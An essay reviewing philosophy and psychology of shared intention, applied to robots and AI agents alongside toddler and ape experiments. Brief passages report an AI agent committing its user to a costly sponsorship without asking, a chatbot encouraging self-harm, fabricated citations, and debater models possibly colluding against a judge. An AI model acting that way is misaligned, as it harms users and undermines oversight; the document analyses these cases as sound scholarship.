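Elisabeth Pacherie's 2013 account, "shared intention lite", relies on team reasoning. Two people share an intention if each thinks of themselves as a member of the team, concludes that a certain action is best for the team, and therefore intends to do their part. The partners don't have to represent each other's intentions in detail, so the account can cover small children. A machine can easily meet the second condition, since it can calculate the best pair of movements and carry out its half. It is harder to tell whether a machine can think of itself as a member of the team. Many industrial controllers already do if that just means calculating in this way, but if it means identifying with the team, it isn't clear what would count as a machine doing so.

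Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* starts with agents that want things but don't make long-term plans, as may be true of small children and many animals. Asarnow imagines a series of creatures, each with an ability the last one lacked. Creature 1, the player of elementary game theory, has beliefs and desires, but none of its desires are about what other creatures do. Creature 2 can want another creature to do something. If it wants both itself and the other creature to walk, Asarnow says it has a "taste for sociality". Creature 3 can also have desires about another creature's desires. It can want them both to walk because they both want to, and want neither of them to do anything that conflicts with what the other most wants.

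Two such creatures walking together match Bratman's conditions nearly one for one, with desires in place of intentions. They can't plan a joint activity such as a party, but one of Bratman's own examples is unplanned. Two friends run into each other on 65th Street and walk together, chatting, until one turns off at 59th. Asarnow argues that if those friends are acting together, so are the creatures.

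One objection is that desires are too precarious for this. Creature 3 could stop wanting to walk at any moment without being irrational, whereas a person who drops an intention for no reason has made a mistake. Asarnow replies that people often make that mistake and still go for walks. For anyone unsatisfied with this reply, Asarnow offers Creature 4, which also makes decisions about what to do now. These decisions last only a short time, and rationality requires them to fit what the creature believes and wants.

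On this scale, machines may be the reverse of toddlers, who plan badly but plainly want company in what they do. An AI system can plan hundreds of steps ahead and have no stake in what its partner does or wants. A robot scored only on the table's final position resembles Creature 1, however far ahead it plans. To make it more like Creature 3, its designers would have to make it care that the person is willingly carrying the table too.

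### Arguing for machines directly

Strasser and Wilby reject two common reasons for excluding machines from joint action. One comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that an agent can't have just a few beliefs and desires. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, you must believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and much else, so an agent has a whole web of attitudes or none. Strasser and Wilby answer that infants and some animals appear to act jointly without such a web. They add that Davidson's view would make it a mystery how any child goes from having no attitudes to having a whole web of them.

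The other reason is Searle's view that mental states are biological, like digestion. Infants are not a counterexample, because they are as biological as adults. As Strasser and Wilby note, people doubt that infants can recognize minds in others, whereas they doubt that machines have minds at all. Strasser and Wilby suggest that the way living things are agents may be only one of several possible ways. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but Searle denies it, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

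In Bratman's view, collaborators must both intend the end, so a cook who helps to make hollandaise sauce at gunpoint isn't collaborating. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine meets this requirement, because its designer or user always supplies the end. They therefore recommend an "AI-stance", which treats the machine, within the domain it was designed for, as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends. In joint action with it, the human would choose what to do and often defer to the machine about how to do it.

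Parts of Strasser and Wilby's (2023) argument have aged. They assumed that a machine works only in its own domain, and that weighing ends would require a general intelligence that was unlikely to arrive soon. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes agents that set their own subgoals, choose among many tools, remember earlier sessions and send messages on a user's behalf. Such agents are not confined to one domain, although a subgoal is still a means rather than an end. When a language model objects to a request or declines it, that looks more like assessing an end. Its developer may have trained it to do so, but people also get many of their ends from parents and teachers. The important question seems to be whether an agent can reconsider its ends, and knowing where they came from doesn't settle that.

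### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention in a way that applies to software. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect.

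Suppose a robot values having the table in the left room at 10 and the effort of carrying it at −1. Carrying the table is worth 9 to the robot, and standing still is worth 0. If the table were going to reach the room regardless, standing still would be worth 10, which is at least as good as 9, so the robot intends the table's arrival. Now suppose that carrying the table also scratches the floor. Guaranteeing the scratch leaves standing still at 0, so the robot doesn't intend the scratch. In general, for the agent's policy π, some alternative policy π′ and a set of outcomes Y, the condition is:

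expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y held at the values π would give it

No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition. This requirement excludes side effects but allows for mixed motives. Someone may give to charity to help people, look good and save tax, when none of these reasons alone would have been enough. They intend all three outcomes, but they don't intend to receive the charity's newsletter.

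The definition uses the agent's own beliefs and values, which are hard to determine from a neural network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral version. An observer holds the outcome fixed and checks whether the agent changes its behavior. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every such change and switches policy only for a strict gain. They first apply the test to a video game agent that earlier researchers had trained to collect a coin that was always at the far right. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the right-hand end, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. Another agent trained with coins in varied places did adapt.

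Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which is evidence that it had intended to get the user medical attention. In another test, GPT-4 was given the goal of making a user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

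The test worked less well in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or changed how it balanced being helpful against being harmless. Either way, the sentence did more than establish that the user already had the knowledge, and such side effects are hard to avoid when changing the wording of a language model's prompt.

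The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat turns off the heating when a room is already warm, so it would seem to intend the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioral definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent. They also distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentions for the future, the kind Bratman's planners rely on.

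Although the definition concerns a single agent making a single decision, the method could be adapted to partners. An experimenter could keep the person's end of the table moving while varying whether the person is willing. A robot that intends to move the table by way of its partner's intention should stop or ask a question when the person is being dragged along, while one that is only using the person as a lifting device would carry on. This would test one of Bratman's conditions without inspecting the robot's internal workings.

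One can also look inside an AI system for something that plays the role Bratman gives to an intention. When a language-model agent writes a plan, keeps it in memory and checks each step against it, the plan plays at least part of that role. But Bratman's planners also accept the rational requirements that come with a plan, which means in part that they are stably disposed to conform to them. An agent that abandons its plan whenever a new message arrives lacks that disposition, so its plan is not much of an intention.

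### Commitment, blame and reasons

In *Acting with AI*, by contrast, Yao argues that current AI systems form no we-intentions, have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. In Yao's account, they create a "functional illusion" of shared activity by adjusting to feedback, breaking a user's goal into steps and keeping track of context. As a result, users treat them as competent partners, delegate more and check less.

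Yao uses this claim to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. In one case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorized the goal, but the sponsorship was not part of any plan he shared. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client generally isn't liable for how the contractor does the work. Responsibility could then fall on whoever built or deployed an agent able to commit its user to such payments without asking, although a user who knowingly gave it blanket authority would share the blame.

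The framework treats other failures differently. A companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm is no longer following any plan the user endorsed, like an employee who goes off on personal business, and Yao would hold its developer strictly liable. Lawyers who file a chatbot's invented citations have failed to check their source, but the developer may share the fault if the interface presented the citations as real. Yao proposes that developers make agents ask before high-risk actions, show their sources and uncertainty, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter without detection.

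These proposals depend on who controlled what, who authorized it and who relied on whom, not on whether the cooperation is an illusion. Yao says explicitly that the liability rules are not derived from Bratman's philosophy. The illusion claim mainly helps explain why people trust agents too much. Yao denies that machines have intentions or commitments, but cites only one source, from 2004, and doesn't argue for the claim.

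A functionalist would reply that some of the supposed imitations may be the real thing. If mutual responsiveness means adjusting to what your partner does and intends, a system that reliably does this is responsive, whatever it is made of. The Davos case doesn't show otherwise, since a human assistant could have signed the same contract. Yao's safeguards would bring an agent closer to Bratman's conditions, because an agent that asks before spending the money helps make its plan fit with its user's. As for common knowledge, Butterfill allows agents to share a goal without knowing that they do, and Asarnow requires only true beliefs, not knowledge.

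The argument about answerability has three premises: partners in a shared intention owe each other something, only an agent that others can hold to account can owe anything, and nobody can hold a machine to account. It therefore needs more than a denial that machines have the right states.

Bratman rejects the first premise. Gilbert accepts it, so on her account a machine that can't owe anything can't be a partner. Strasser and Wilby weaken the second premise by treating responsibility as a matter of degree. A machine might bear a limited share of it within one task, especially where the machine is the expert on how to reach the goal and acts too fast for a person to step in. They admit that it seems senseless to blame or forgive a machine, and that nobody knows how to punish one. They wonder whether liability insurance could help. Insurance would compensate the person who was let down, but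 that person still couldn't get an answer from the machine.

The third premise matches how the law currently works. Yao cites a California statute under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defense. Responsibility stays with the people and companies behind the machine. An injured user can sue them, but the law doesn't treat the machine itself as a party that could be in the wrong.

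A further objection is that machines can't give and accept reasons. Strasser and Wilby quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett on Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. If Watson could ever take a full part in giving and evaluating reasons, Dennett wrote, it would "cease to be merely a tool and become a colleague". Current language models produce reasons on request and often revise a plan when a user points out a mistake, which Watson could not do. Whether this is full participation depends partly on whether the reasons a model states are the ones that guided it. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) reports another objection, which no amount of skill would overcome. It draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer and holds that real understanding requires lived experience, so a person working with an AI system is only ever using a tool.

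*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* rejects that conclusion, though it agrees that AI lacks psychological representations and subjective value judgments. It argues that critics are wrong to focus on the machine alone. On its account, a doctor and a diagnostic system can together form a collective agent if their goals align, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable, even though the system alone intends nothing. But whether a person and a robot together form a third agent is a different question from whether the robot is the person's partner.

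### When a group behaves like one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a precise criterion for that third agent. A group is a collective agent if treating it as a single rational agent with a goal successfully predicts what it does, even when circumstances change. The test compares a detailed model of the individuals with a simple model in which one agent stands for all of them. One can intervene on the individuals in the detailed model and translate the result into the terms of the simple model, or translate the intervention first and use the simple model to predict the result. If the two answers match for every intervention that can be translated, the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one.

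Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a common design for learning systems with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor picks actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained to predict rewards accurately. Neither part has the objective of maximizing reward. The researchers prove, for a simple one-step version, that the pair nevertheless acts as a single agent that maximizes reward.

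They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, the single-agent model cut the error by 88.6% when countries followed the median vote, and by 95.0% under an idealized mechanism that gives voters a reason to report their preferences truthfully. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model's predictions were 9.3% worse than assuming no change, perhaps partly because it was hard to fit a model to such an erratic process.

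The citizens in this simulation share no intention, because they want different things and each votes for what suits them. The actor and critic have no attitudes towards each other. So a group can be a collective agent by this criterion without a shared intention. The reverse also seems possible. Friends who agree to let a coin toss decide each turn of their walk share an intention to walk together, but nobody could predict their route by treating them as one agent with a destination.

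For the table, the criterion gives a true but not very helpful answer. If the person is told to use the right-hand door instead of the left, the pair goes right, as one would predict by treating them as a single agent that wants the table in a certain room. But the prediction would work just as well if the robot only yielded to the person's push, because the person supplies the goal. The criterion is more useful where nobody is supposed to be cooperating. Some proposals for overseeing AI have two systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and these proposals fail if the debaters are in effect working as a team. Jørgensen and colleagues take a first step toward ruling this out by proving that, under certain conditions, a system can't be an agent in any interesting sense if its parts don't adapt to changes elsewhere in it.

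### What evidence could settle

Experiments can settle some of these disputes, such as whether a robot expects its partner to lift or whether an AI agent sticks to a plan when something distracts it. Almost all of Butterfill's requirements for a shared goal can be tested in this way, but people could concede that a machine meets all the testable ones and still deny that it can be a partner.

Bratman's main conditions raise both empirical and conceptual questions. Researchers can find out whether a robot's behavior depends on its partner's willingness. Whether that behavior shows an intention also depends on what an intention is, and a philosopher who thinks intentions must be biological or conscious won't accept any behavior as proof. What a system represents about its partner's knowledge is also an empirical question, but philosophers still disagree about whether joint action requires common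 knowledge even between people.

The dispute about obligation is mostly conceptual. Surveys can show whether people think that partners owe each other something, but they can't settle whether a shared intention is possible without that obligation, which is where Bratman and Gilbert disagree. If Gilbert is right, the next question is what it takes to owe something, since a machine could become much more capable without becoming a suitable target for blame.

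Evidence about how a system handles reasons could persuade more people. Researchers can give a system good and bad arguments for changing a plan and check whether it responds only to the good ones. They can also test whether its stated reasons are the ones that affected its choice. A system that did well on both tests would satisfy many people who share Dennett's view, though not those who think a partner must also have something to lose.

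## Joint attention and commitment in young children

One-year-olds can't say what they intend. To find out whether a young child is acting with an adult or only alongside one, psychologists create situations in which the child would behave differently in each case, such as a game that the adult stops playing halfway through. Researchers can use the same situations to test any partner, including a machine that talks fluently about teamwork.

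### Looking at the same thing together

Joint attention requires that two people look at the same thing and both know that they are looking at it together. An infant and her father may both look at a dog without this shared awareness, whether they noticed it separately or she looked because he did. Researchers look for the awareness in how infants follow another person's gaze, look back and forth between a person and an object, and point.

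In 1975, Michael Scaife and Jerome Bruner published the first comparison of gaze following at different ages. Most infants of 8 to 10 months turned to look where an adult was looking, and all those of 11 to 14 months did. Infants already tend to turn in roughly the right direction at six months, but they can't follow someone's gaze to a place outside their own field of view until about 18 months. Gaze following doesn't require an interest in the other person. If interesting things tend to be where adults look, an infant has a good reason to look there too, whether or not the adult knows it. Rhesus monkeys also follow gaze, and a small patch of their brains responds to whatever another monkey is looking at.

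From about nine months, infants also alternate their gaze. The girl looks at the dog, then at her father's face, then at the dog again. She is keeping track of both, and if her father looks back at her, each can see that the other has seen the dog. This is better evidence of joint attention but still ambiguous, because infants this age also look at adults' faces to find out whether something is safe.

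Pointing is easier to interpret, because an observer can check what satisfies the infant. If she points at a biscuit because she wants it, she should stop once she has it. If she points at a dog to share her interest in it, she should be content when her father looks at the dog and back at her, and should keep trying if he looks only at her finger. Pointing to share usually appears around the first birthday, although some accounts put the first signs at eight months.

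Joint attention does not require sight. Blind infants establish it through sound or by feeling another person's hand on an object, though they may do so later than sighted infants.

### The shared intentionality hypothesis

Michael Tomasello, Malinda Carpenter and colleagues proposed in *Understanding and Sharing Intentions* (2005) that humans differ from other apes mainly in their ability and desire to take part in activities with shared goals. Other apes can work out what somebody is trying to do, but on this hypothesis they lack the motive to share goals and experiences with others and the kind of thinking that doing so requires. If so, a capacity that appears in children's earliest games would help explain language, teaching and social institutions.

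The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. Children should join in activities that bring no reward except the activity itself, and when a partner stops, they should try to restart the joint activity. Other apes should cooperate when it benefits them, and should treat a partner who stops as they would any other obstacle.

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, used a working definition of a joint goal close to Bratman's account. Each partner has the goal of getting a toy out of a box, and also the goal that the other has that goal. They added that a joint goal implies a commitment, so a child whose partner gives up should try to persuade the partner to recommit. Bratman wouldn't accept that addition as part of the definition, although the paper cites him alongside Gilbert, Searle and Tuomela as if all four agreed.

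### When the adult stops playing

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello tested sixteen children aged 18 months and sixteen aged 24 months on four tasks that each needed two people. In one, a player had to push a cylinder up and hold it there while the other reached in from the opposite side for a toy. In another, the players had to pull both ends of a tube that was too long for a child to open alone. The other two tasks were games with nothing to win. In one, the players sent a wooden block down one of two sloping tubes and caught it in a tin can. In the other, they bounced the block on a small trampoline that collapsed unless both held the rim.

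After two successful rounds, the adult stopped for 15 seconds during each of the next two. He looked at the child but didn't respond to anything the child did.

Every child tried at least once to get the adult to start again. They pointed at the opening, pushed his end of the tube towards him, or spoke to him ("Man!", "Lift it"). They did so during 60% of the interruptions at 18 months and 64% at 24 months. The older children spoke more and were better at timing their actions to fit the adult's. Thirty of the 32 children tried at least once to put a toy back in the apparatus, which suggests that they wanted to continue the activity and not just to have the toy.

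Warneken and colleagues classified each interruption by what the child mostly did. Children mostly tried to re-engage the adult in 22% of interruptions at 18 months and 38% at 24 months. The younger children more often tried to do the task alone (29%), and in the remaining interruptions they waited or lost interest. The researchers write that the children seldom carried on by themselves, but their figures for the younger group hardly support this. Toddlers can try to bring a partner back, but these results don't show that they usually do.

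The researchers then gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees that humans had raised, with a familiar caretaker as the partner and food in place of toys. The chimpanzees coordinated reasonably well when there was food to get. They had no interest in the trampoline, though they sometimes took the bell that was meant to bounce on it and played with that. During 22 interruptions, they tried to manage alone 11 times, gave up on the task 8 times and waited 3 times. The researchers saw none of them signal to the caretaker, although on other occasions the same animals had handed people containers that they couldn't open themselves. But the sample was very small, and the researchers couldn't reliably tell where the chimpanzees were looking, so they may have missed requests made with the eyes.

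### A partner or a tool

A toddler who points at the cylinder may have no joint goal with the adult and may just be trying to get a useful tool working again, as you might shake a torch that has gone out. The 2006 paper acknowledges that its experiment couldn't exclude this "social tool" reading. *Collaborative partner or social tool* (Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello, 2012) reports another experiment designed to test it.

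They varied whether the child needed the adult to play and why the adult stopped. In half the games the child needed the adult, as with the cylinder. In the other half the child could carry on alone, as when the child and the adult each rolled a toy train down a separate ramp. Sometimes the adult was unable to continue, for example because she had knocked her train to the floor ("Oh, whoops!"). At other times she was unwilling to continue, and put the train on the floor on purpose, saying "Well, no".

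A child who sees the adult as a tool should encourage her mainly in the games that require her. The study included 24 children at each age. The figures below show the share of interruptions in which they encouraged the adult by gesture or speech.

| Age | Adult unable to continue | Adult unwilling to continue | Adult needed | Adult not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 39% | 26% | 34% | 31% |
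| 21 months | 33% | 19% | 27% | 27% |

Whether the child needed the adult made almost no difference, which the social tool reading can't easily explain. However, a study with 24 children in each group could miss a moderate difference. The result also doesn't show why the children wanted the adult back. They may have found it more fun to roll trains with somebody else, which needn't involve a joint intention.

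The children distinguished between an adult who couldn't continue and one who wouldn't. The evidence is weaker for the younger group because the researchers used a one-sided statistical test. The main comparison would have missed the usual threshold on the two-sided test they had used for the older children. A simpler explanation is that toddlers like to help, and someone who has dropped a train needs help, whereas someone who put it down on purpose doesn't. Helping of this kind isn't unique to humans and doesn't require a joint goal. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person as much as human infants did, whether or not they got a reward.

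The predictions behind the two experiments are also somewhat at odds. In 2006, the researchers expected a child with a joint goal to try to persuade a partner who had reneged on it. In 2012, they expected such a child to make less effort with a partner who had reneged than with one who was stuck. Both predictions are reasonable, but a theory that allows both is harder to refute.

Protests may be more informative, because a child who protests is complaining that the partner stopped rather than offering help. Six of the 27-month-olds protested at least once ("No!", "Come on!"), always when the adult was unwilling to continue. Protests occurred in only 6% of those interruptions, and Warneken and colleagues advise caution about them. Only one 21-month-old protested, once.

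### How much the adult supplies

The adult may also contribute much of what makes the activity joint. Wilby (2020), in *Modest Sociality, Minimal Cooperation and Natural Intersubjectivity*, accepts that infants act jointly but argues that they need an adult partner to do it.

Wilby starts from the gap between a plan and the movements that carry it out. Two people may intend to dance the next tango together, but that intention doesn't determine where either should step at a given moment. When someone acts alone, attention lets the earlier intention guide the movement. Wilby argues that joint attention does the same for partners, letting a shared plan guide what both of them do. An infant who can attend jointly can therefore help carry out a plan before she can make one, as long as the adult has the larger plan in mind. On this view, what the infant does is an early form of adult joint action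 rather than a different kind of activity.

Children do worse with partners their own age, as we would expect if Wilby is right. In the early 1990s, Celia Brownell and Michael Carriger gave pairs of toddlers a task in which one had to work a spring-loaded handle so that the other could grab some toys. The 12-month-olds could not do it, the 18-month-olds succeeded only by accident, and only children aged 24 months or older succeeded repeatedly. When these partnerships broke down, children under 30 months almost never used a gesture or a command to repair them. Children in the 2006 experiment, who had an adult partner, did so when they were a year younger.

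In defence of that experiment, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello point out that the adult never told the children what to do, barely adjusted to them, and did nothing during the interruptions. But he had also started every game, stayed on task and kept looking at the child while he waited, all things that another toddler fails to do.

A robot that carries a table well with a patient, experienced person may be getting the kind of help that a toddler gets from an adult. Pairing it with a distracted or inexperienced partner would better show what the robot contributes.

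### Commitment at about three

Children under three collaborate, but according to Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), they show no reliable signs of regarding themselves as committed to the collaboration. The best evidence that this changes at about age three comes from experiments that compare children who have agreed to do something together with children who haven't.

In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009), Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues had an adult either agree with a child to play a game together or just join in with what the child was already doing. The adult then stopped playing. Three-year-olds were more likely to wait for her or try to bring her back if she had agreed to play, but two-year-olds reacted much the same in both cases. This is a problem for the interruption experiments with toddlers, since it suggests that toddlers will try to re-engage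 an adult who never committed to anything.

In a second experiment, Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues tempted children away from the game with something more attractive. Three- and four-year-olds who had agreed to play were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her the toy, and some more or less apologized. They didn't wait for her consent, which fits what Gomez-Lavin and Rachar found in adults. This gives little support to Gilbert's concurrence criterion, unless the adult and the child had an unspoken understanding that the child could leave.

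*Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals* (Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello, 2012) examines whether young children keep working on a joint task when continuing no longer benefits them. In the experiment, 48 children aged two and a half or three and a half worked in pairs, with no adult to hold the activity together, on an apparatus that gave one of them a reward early. That child then had to keep working for the other to get anything. The older children eagerly did so, while the younger ones did not. Confusion doesn't explain the difference, because a second study confirmed that children of two and a half understood how the apparatus worked. General kindness doesn't fully explain it either, because the older children were less ready to help when the two had not been collaborating.

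In *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) looked for other effects of making a joint commitment. Three-year-olds either committed to doing a puzzle with a puppet or worked on a separate puzzle beside it. Those who had committed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it and take over its part when it couldn't manage. They were not clearly more likely to tell on it for cheating or to split the rewards equally afterwards. However, Kachel and colleagues cite other evidence that three-year-olds share more fairly after collaborating, so it is unclear whether the commitment still affects them once the task is finished.

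Three-year-olds also respond differently depending on why a joint task fails. If a partner deliberately abandons the task, the children get upset, object, and may tell someone later. If the partner doesn't seem to know what to do, they teach the partner, and if the equipment breaks, they blame it. Their objections resemble Rom's complaint to Queenie in Gilbert's example, and are much clearer evidence of a sense of obligation than the few protests from 27-month-olds.

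The change at three may not be as sharp as these results suggest. When an adult describes an activity using "we" instead of "you", four-year-olds become more reluctant to leave for a better game, and three-year-olds still leave but more often announce that they are leaving. Vasil, Provençal and Tomasello (2024), in *Effects of "We"-framing and partner number*, extended this work to two-year-olds and reported the first manipulation that reliably changed their sense of commitment. They suggest that two-year-olds may feel some responsibility towards a partner without yet fully understanding it as an obligation.

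Even so, the order in which these behaviours appear seems informative. Children act with others and try to keep a partner involved for a year or more before they clearly treat the partner as having a claim on them. Gilbert could say that they don't share intentions until the later stage. Bratman allows for shared intention without obligation, but his conditions may be too demanding for the younger children, as Butterfill argued. On either view, an agent could be quite good at acting jointly without any sense of owing its partner anything.

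These experiments don't show where the sense of commitment comes from. Three-year-olds have had an extra year of adults telling them to take turns and say goodbye, and a child could learn to do these things as good manners before understanding the reasons for them. Tomasello is also a co-author of nearly all the experiments on commitment described here, so they are less independent than a reader might assume from their number.

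### Apes that ask a partner to go on

The 2006 chimpanzee results have not held up well as evidence of a sharp difference between humans and other apes. By 2012, Warneken and colleagues were citing reports that some primates, in some situations, urge a person or another animal to resume a social activity.

A larger experiment has since tested this with an activity that apes enjoy. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* describes a tug-of-war between a person and each of 23 apes: 13 adult bonobos, 5 infant bonobos and 5 adult chimpanzees. When the person suddenly stopped pulling, more than 60% of the adults signalled to them on the first trial, and the two species did not differ. Infant bonobos rarely signalled, and never on the first trial. When infants signalled, they mostly touched the person, whereas adults often did something related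 to the game.

The difference between adults and infants may help explain the earlier failure. The three chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment were between two and a half and four and a half years old, which is young for a chimpanzee, and two of the four tasks were games that held little interest for them. But the social tool objection applies to the new result too. You can't play tug-of-war alone, so an ape might signal to the person only to get them to pull the rope again. Anyone who concludes from this experiment that apes share goals has to accept the same inference from the 2006 results for toddlers.

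Apes also appear to mark the beginning and end of what they do together. Raphaela Heesen and colleagues (2021) watched captive bonobos and chimpanzees play with and groom each other, and reported that partners usually exchanged looks or signals before starting and again before stopping. Bonobos with a close relationship spent less time on these exchanges. It is harder to tell whether an ape that signals before leaving thinks it owes its partner notice. It may signal only to prevent a misunderstanding, since leaving abruptly could startle the partner or provoke a chase.

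However, the 2012 paper cites an experiment in which chimpanzees, unlike three-year-olds, did not stay committed to a joint task after getting their own reward. The remaining difference between humans and apes may therefore be in what partners do for each other once they have nothing more to gain. This claim would be narrower than the one Tomasello and colleagues made in 2005.

### Tests for any partner

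This research yields four behavioural tests that don't require the partner to be human. In each, the evidence is a difference in behaviour between two situations. For example, a two-year-old who tries to re-engage everybody, whether or not they had agreed to play, has not yet shown an understanding of joint commitment.

| Test | Situation | What a committed partner does | Comparison that rules out a simpler explanation |
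|---|---|---|---|
| Re-engaging | The other party stops partway through | Signals to them to resume, instead of leaving or taking over | The other party stops, but the result doesn't depend on them |
| Helping with the other's role | The other party can't do their share, or hasn't yet been rewarded | Helps, or keeps going until both are done | The other party has the same difficulty in a separate task |
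| Announcing exit | Something better comes along | Gives notice before leaving | The two were working side by side and had agreed to nothing |
| Protesting | The other party quits on purpose | Objects | The other party stops because of ignorance or a fault in the equipment |

Suppose a robot is carrying a table with a person when it receives an order to go elsewhere. If the robot beeps whenever it opens its gripper, it gives notice in a sense, but it would also beep if it were carrying the table alone. To pass the test, it would have to warn the person because the person is relying on it, so it should behave differently when nobody is at the other end.

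The tests also differ in how strongly they indicate a shared intention. Helping is the weakest sign, since chimpanzees help strangers with whom they have no joint task, although continuing to help after getting one's own reward is stronger evidence. Trying to re-engage a partner shows at least that one has a use for them. Giving notice and protesting are closer to what Gilbert and Roth mean by answerability, because giving notice treats the partner as having a claim on oneself, and protesting makes a claim on the partner. Designers have obvious reasons to build robots that help and give warning, but less reason to build one that protests when its owner abandons a joint task.

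## Gaze and commitment between people and robots

Researchers usually script what a social robot does, so most experiments test only the human's part in a shared intention. Fewer test the machine's part, for example by checking whether an AI system can tell what a person is looking at.

### Following a robot's gaze

Adults follow another person's gaze, but when a swivel chair turns, they don't look where it is facing. In *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants*, Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010) investigated what makes 18-month-olds treat a robot more like a person than a chair.

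Sixty-four infants, in four groups of 16, sat opposite a metallic humanoid robot 50 cm tall. Each infant watched the robot and an adult for less than two minutes. One group saw them play together. The robot touched its torso when the adult asked "Where is your tummy?", and each copied the other's arm movements. The other three groups saw the adult sit still, the two act out of step, or the robot do nothing. The adult then left, and the robot turned its head four times towards one of two toys.

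| What the infant had watched | Infants who followed the robot's gaze at least once | Average score, from −4 to +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and adult play together | 13 of 16 | 0.56 |
| Robot moves, adult sits still | 7 of 16 | 0.38 |
| Both move, but out of step | 9 of 16 | 0.06 |
| Adult talks and gestures, robot does nothing | 3 of 16 | −0.31 |

The score adds a point when the infant looks first at the correct toy and subtracts one when the infant looks first at the other. It suggests a weaker effect than the count of infants does, because an infant looking around at random will often follow the robot at least once in four tries. Even the infants who had seen the robot play averaged about half a point. With groups this small, the gap between 13 infants and 9 could be chance. The gap between 13 and 3 is much stronger evidence, although the robot that did nothing also did not make the arm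 movements that drew attention to the other robots during the test.

Infants still seem to respond more readily to people. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, 32 infants watched videos of a person or a humanoid robot acting on an object while looking towards or away from it. Gaze direction affected the infants' attention to the object more when the actor was human.

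With adults, researchers can measure attention in milliseconds. People usually identify something faster if it appears where a face has just looked. Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing* with iCub, a humanoid robot about a metre tall. The robot looked either into the participant's eyes or down at the table, then turned its head towards one of two screens. A letter flashed on one screen, and the participant pressed a button to identify it.

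In one experiment, with 33 people in the analysis, the letter was equally likely to appear on either screen. After eye contact, people responded 29.5 milliseconds faster when it appeared where the robot was looking. Without eye contact, they were only 6.2 milliseconds faster, which was indistinguishable from zero. In another experiment, with 33 different people, the letter appeared where the robot looked only a quarter of the time, so its gaze was misleading. People still followed the robot's gaze slightly if it had looked down first (9.2 milliseconds), but not if it had made eye contact (−4.7 milliseconds, also indistinguishable from zero). Setting aside stable differences between participants, eye contact accounted for 19% of the variation in the effect of gaze in the first experiment and 13% in the second.

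Kompatsiari and colleagues suggest that eye contact gives people more control over their attention, so that they follow a gaze when it does no harm and resist it when it misleads them. The second experiment also shortened the delay before the letter appeared, from one second to half a second. The shorter delay probably doesn't explain the reversal, because another study with the short delay and an uninformative gaze found that people followed the robot with or without eye contact.

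Participants in both experiments said they felt more engaged with the robot when it made eye contact. In the first, they rated their engagement at 7.1 out of 10 with eye contact and 5.8 without. But those who reported more engagement were not more likely to follow the robot's gaze, so asking people how they feel about working with a robot is a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

A robot's gaze can also affect how people treat it. *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* describes an experiment by Schellen and colleagues in which people chose whether to give iCub honest or deceptive feedback. They deceived it less often after trials in which it had looked them in the eye.

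### What the robots were doing

The robot that played with the adult could not understand her questions. An operator in the next room watched the session and triggered each movement. Adults who saw the performance without knowing about the operator thought the robot had sensors that let it respond to her.

Meltzoff and colleagues also replayed the same robot movements to infants whose adult sat still or acted out of step. The robot's understanding was the same in every group, so any difference between these groups came from the adult's behaviour. Infants may have judged the robot partly by how the adult treated it.

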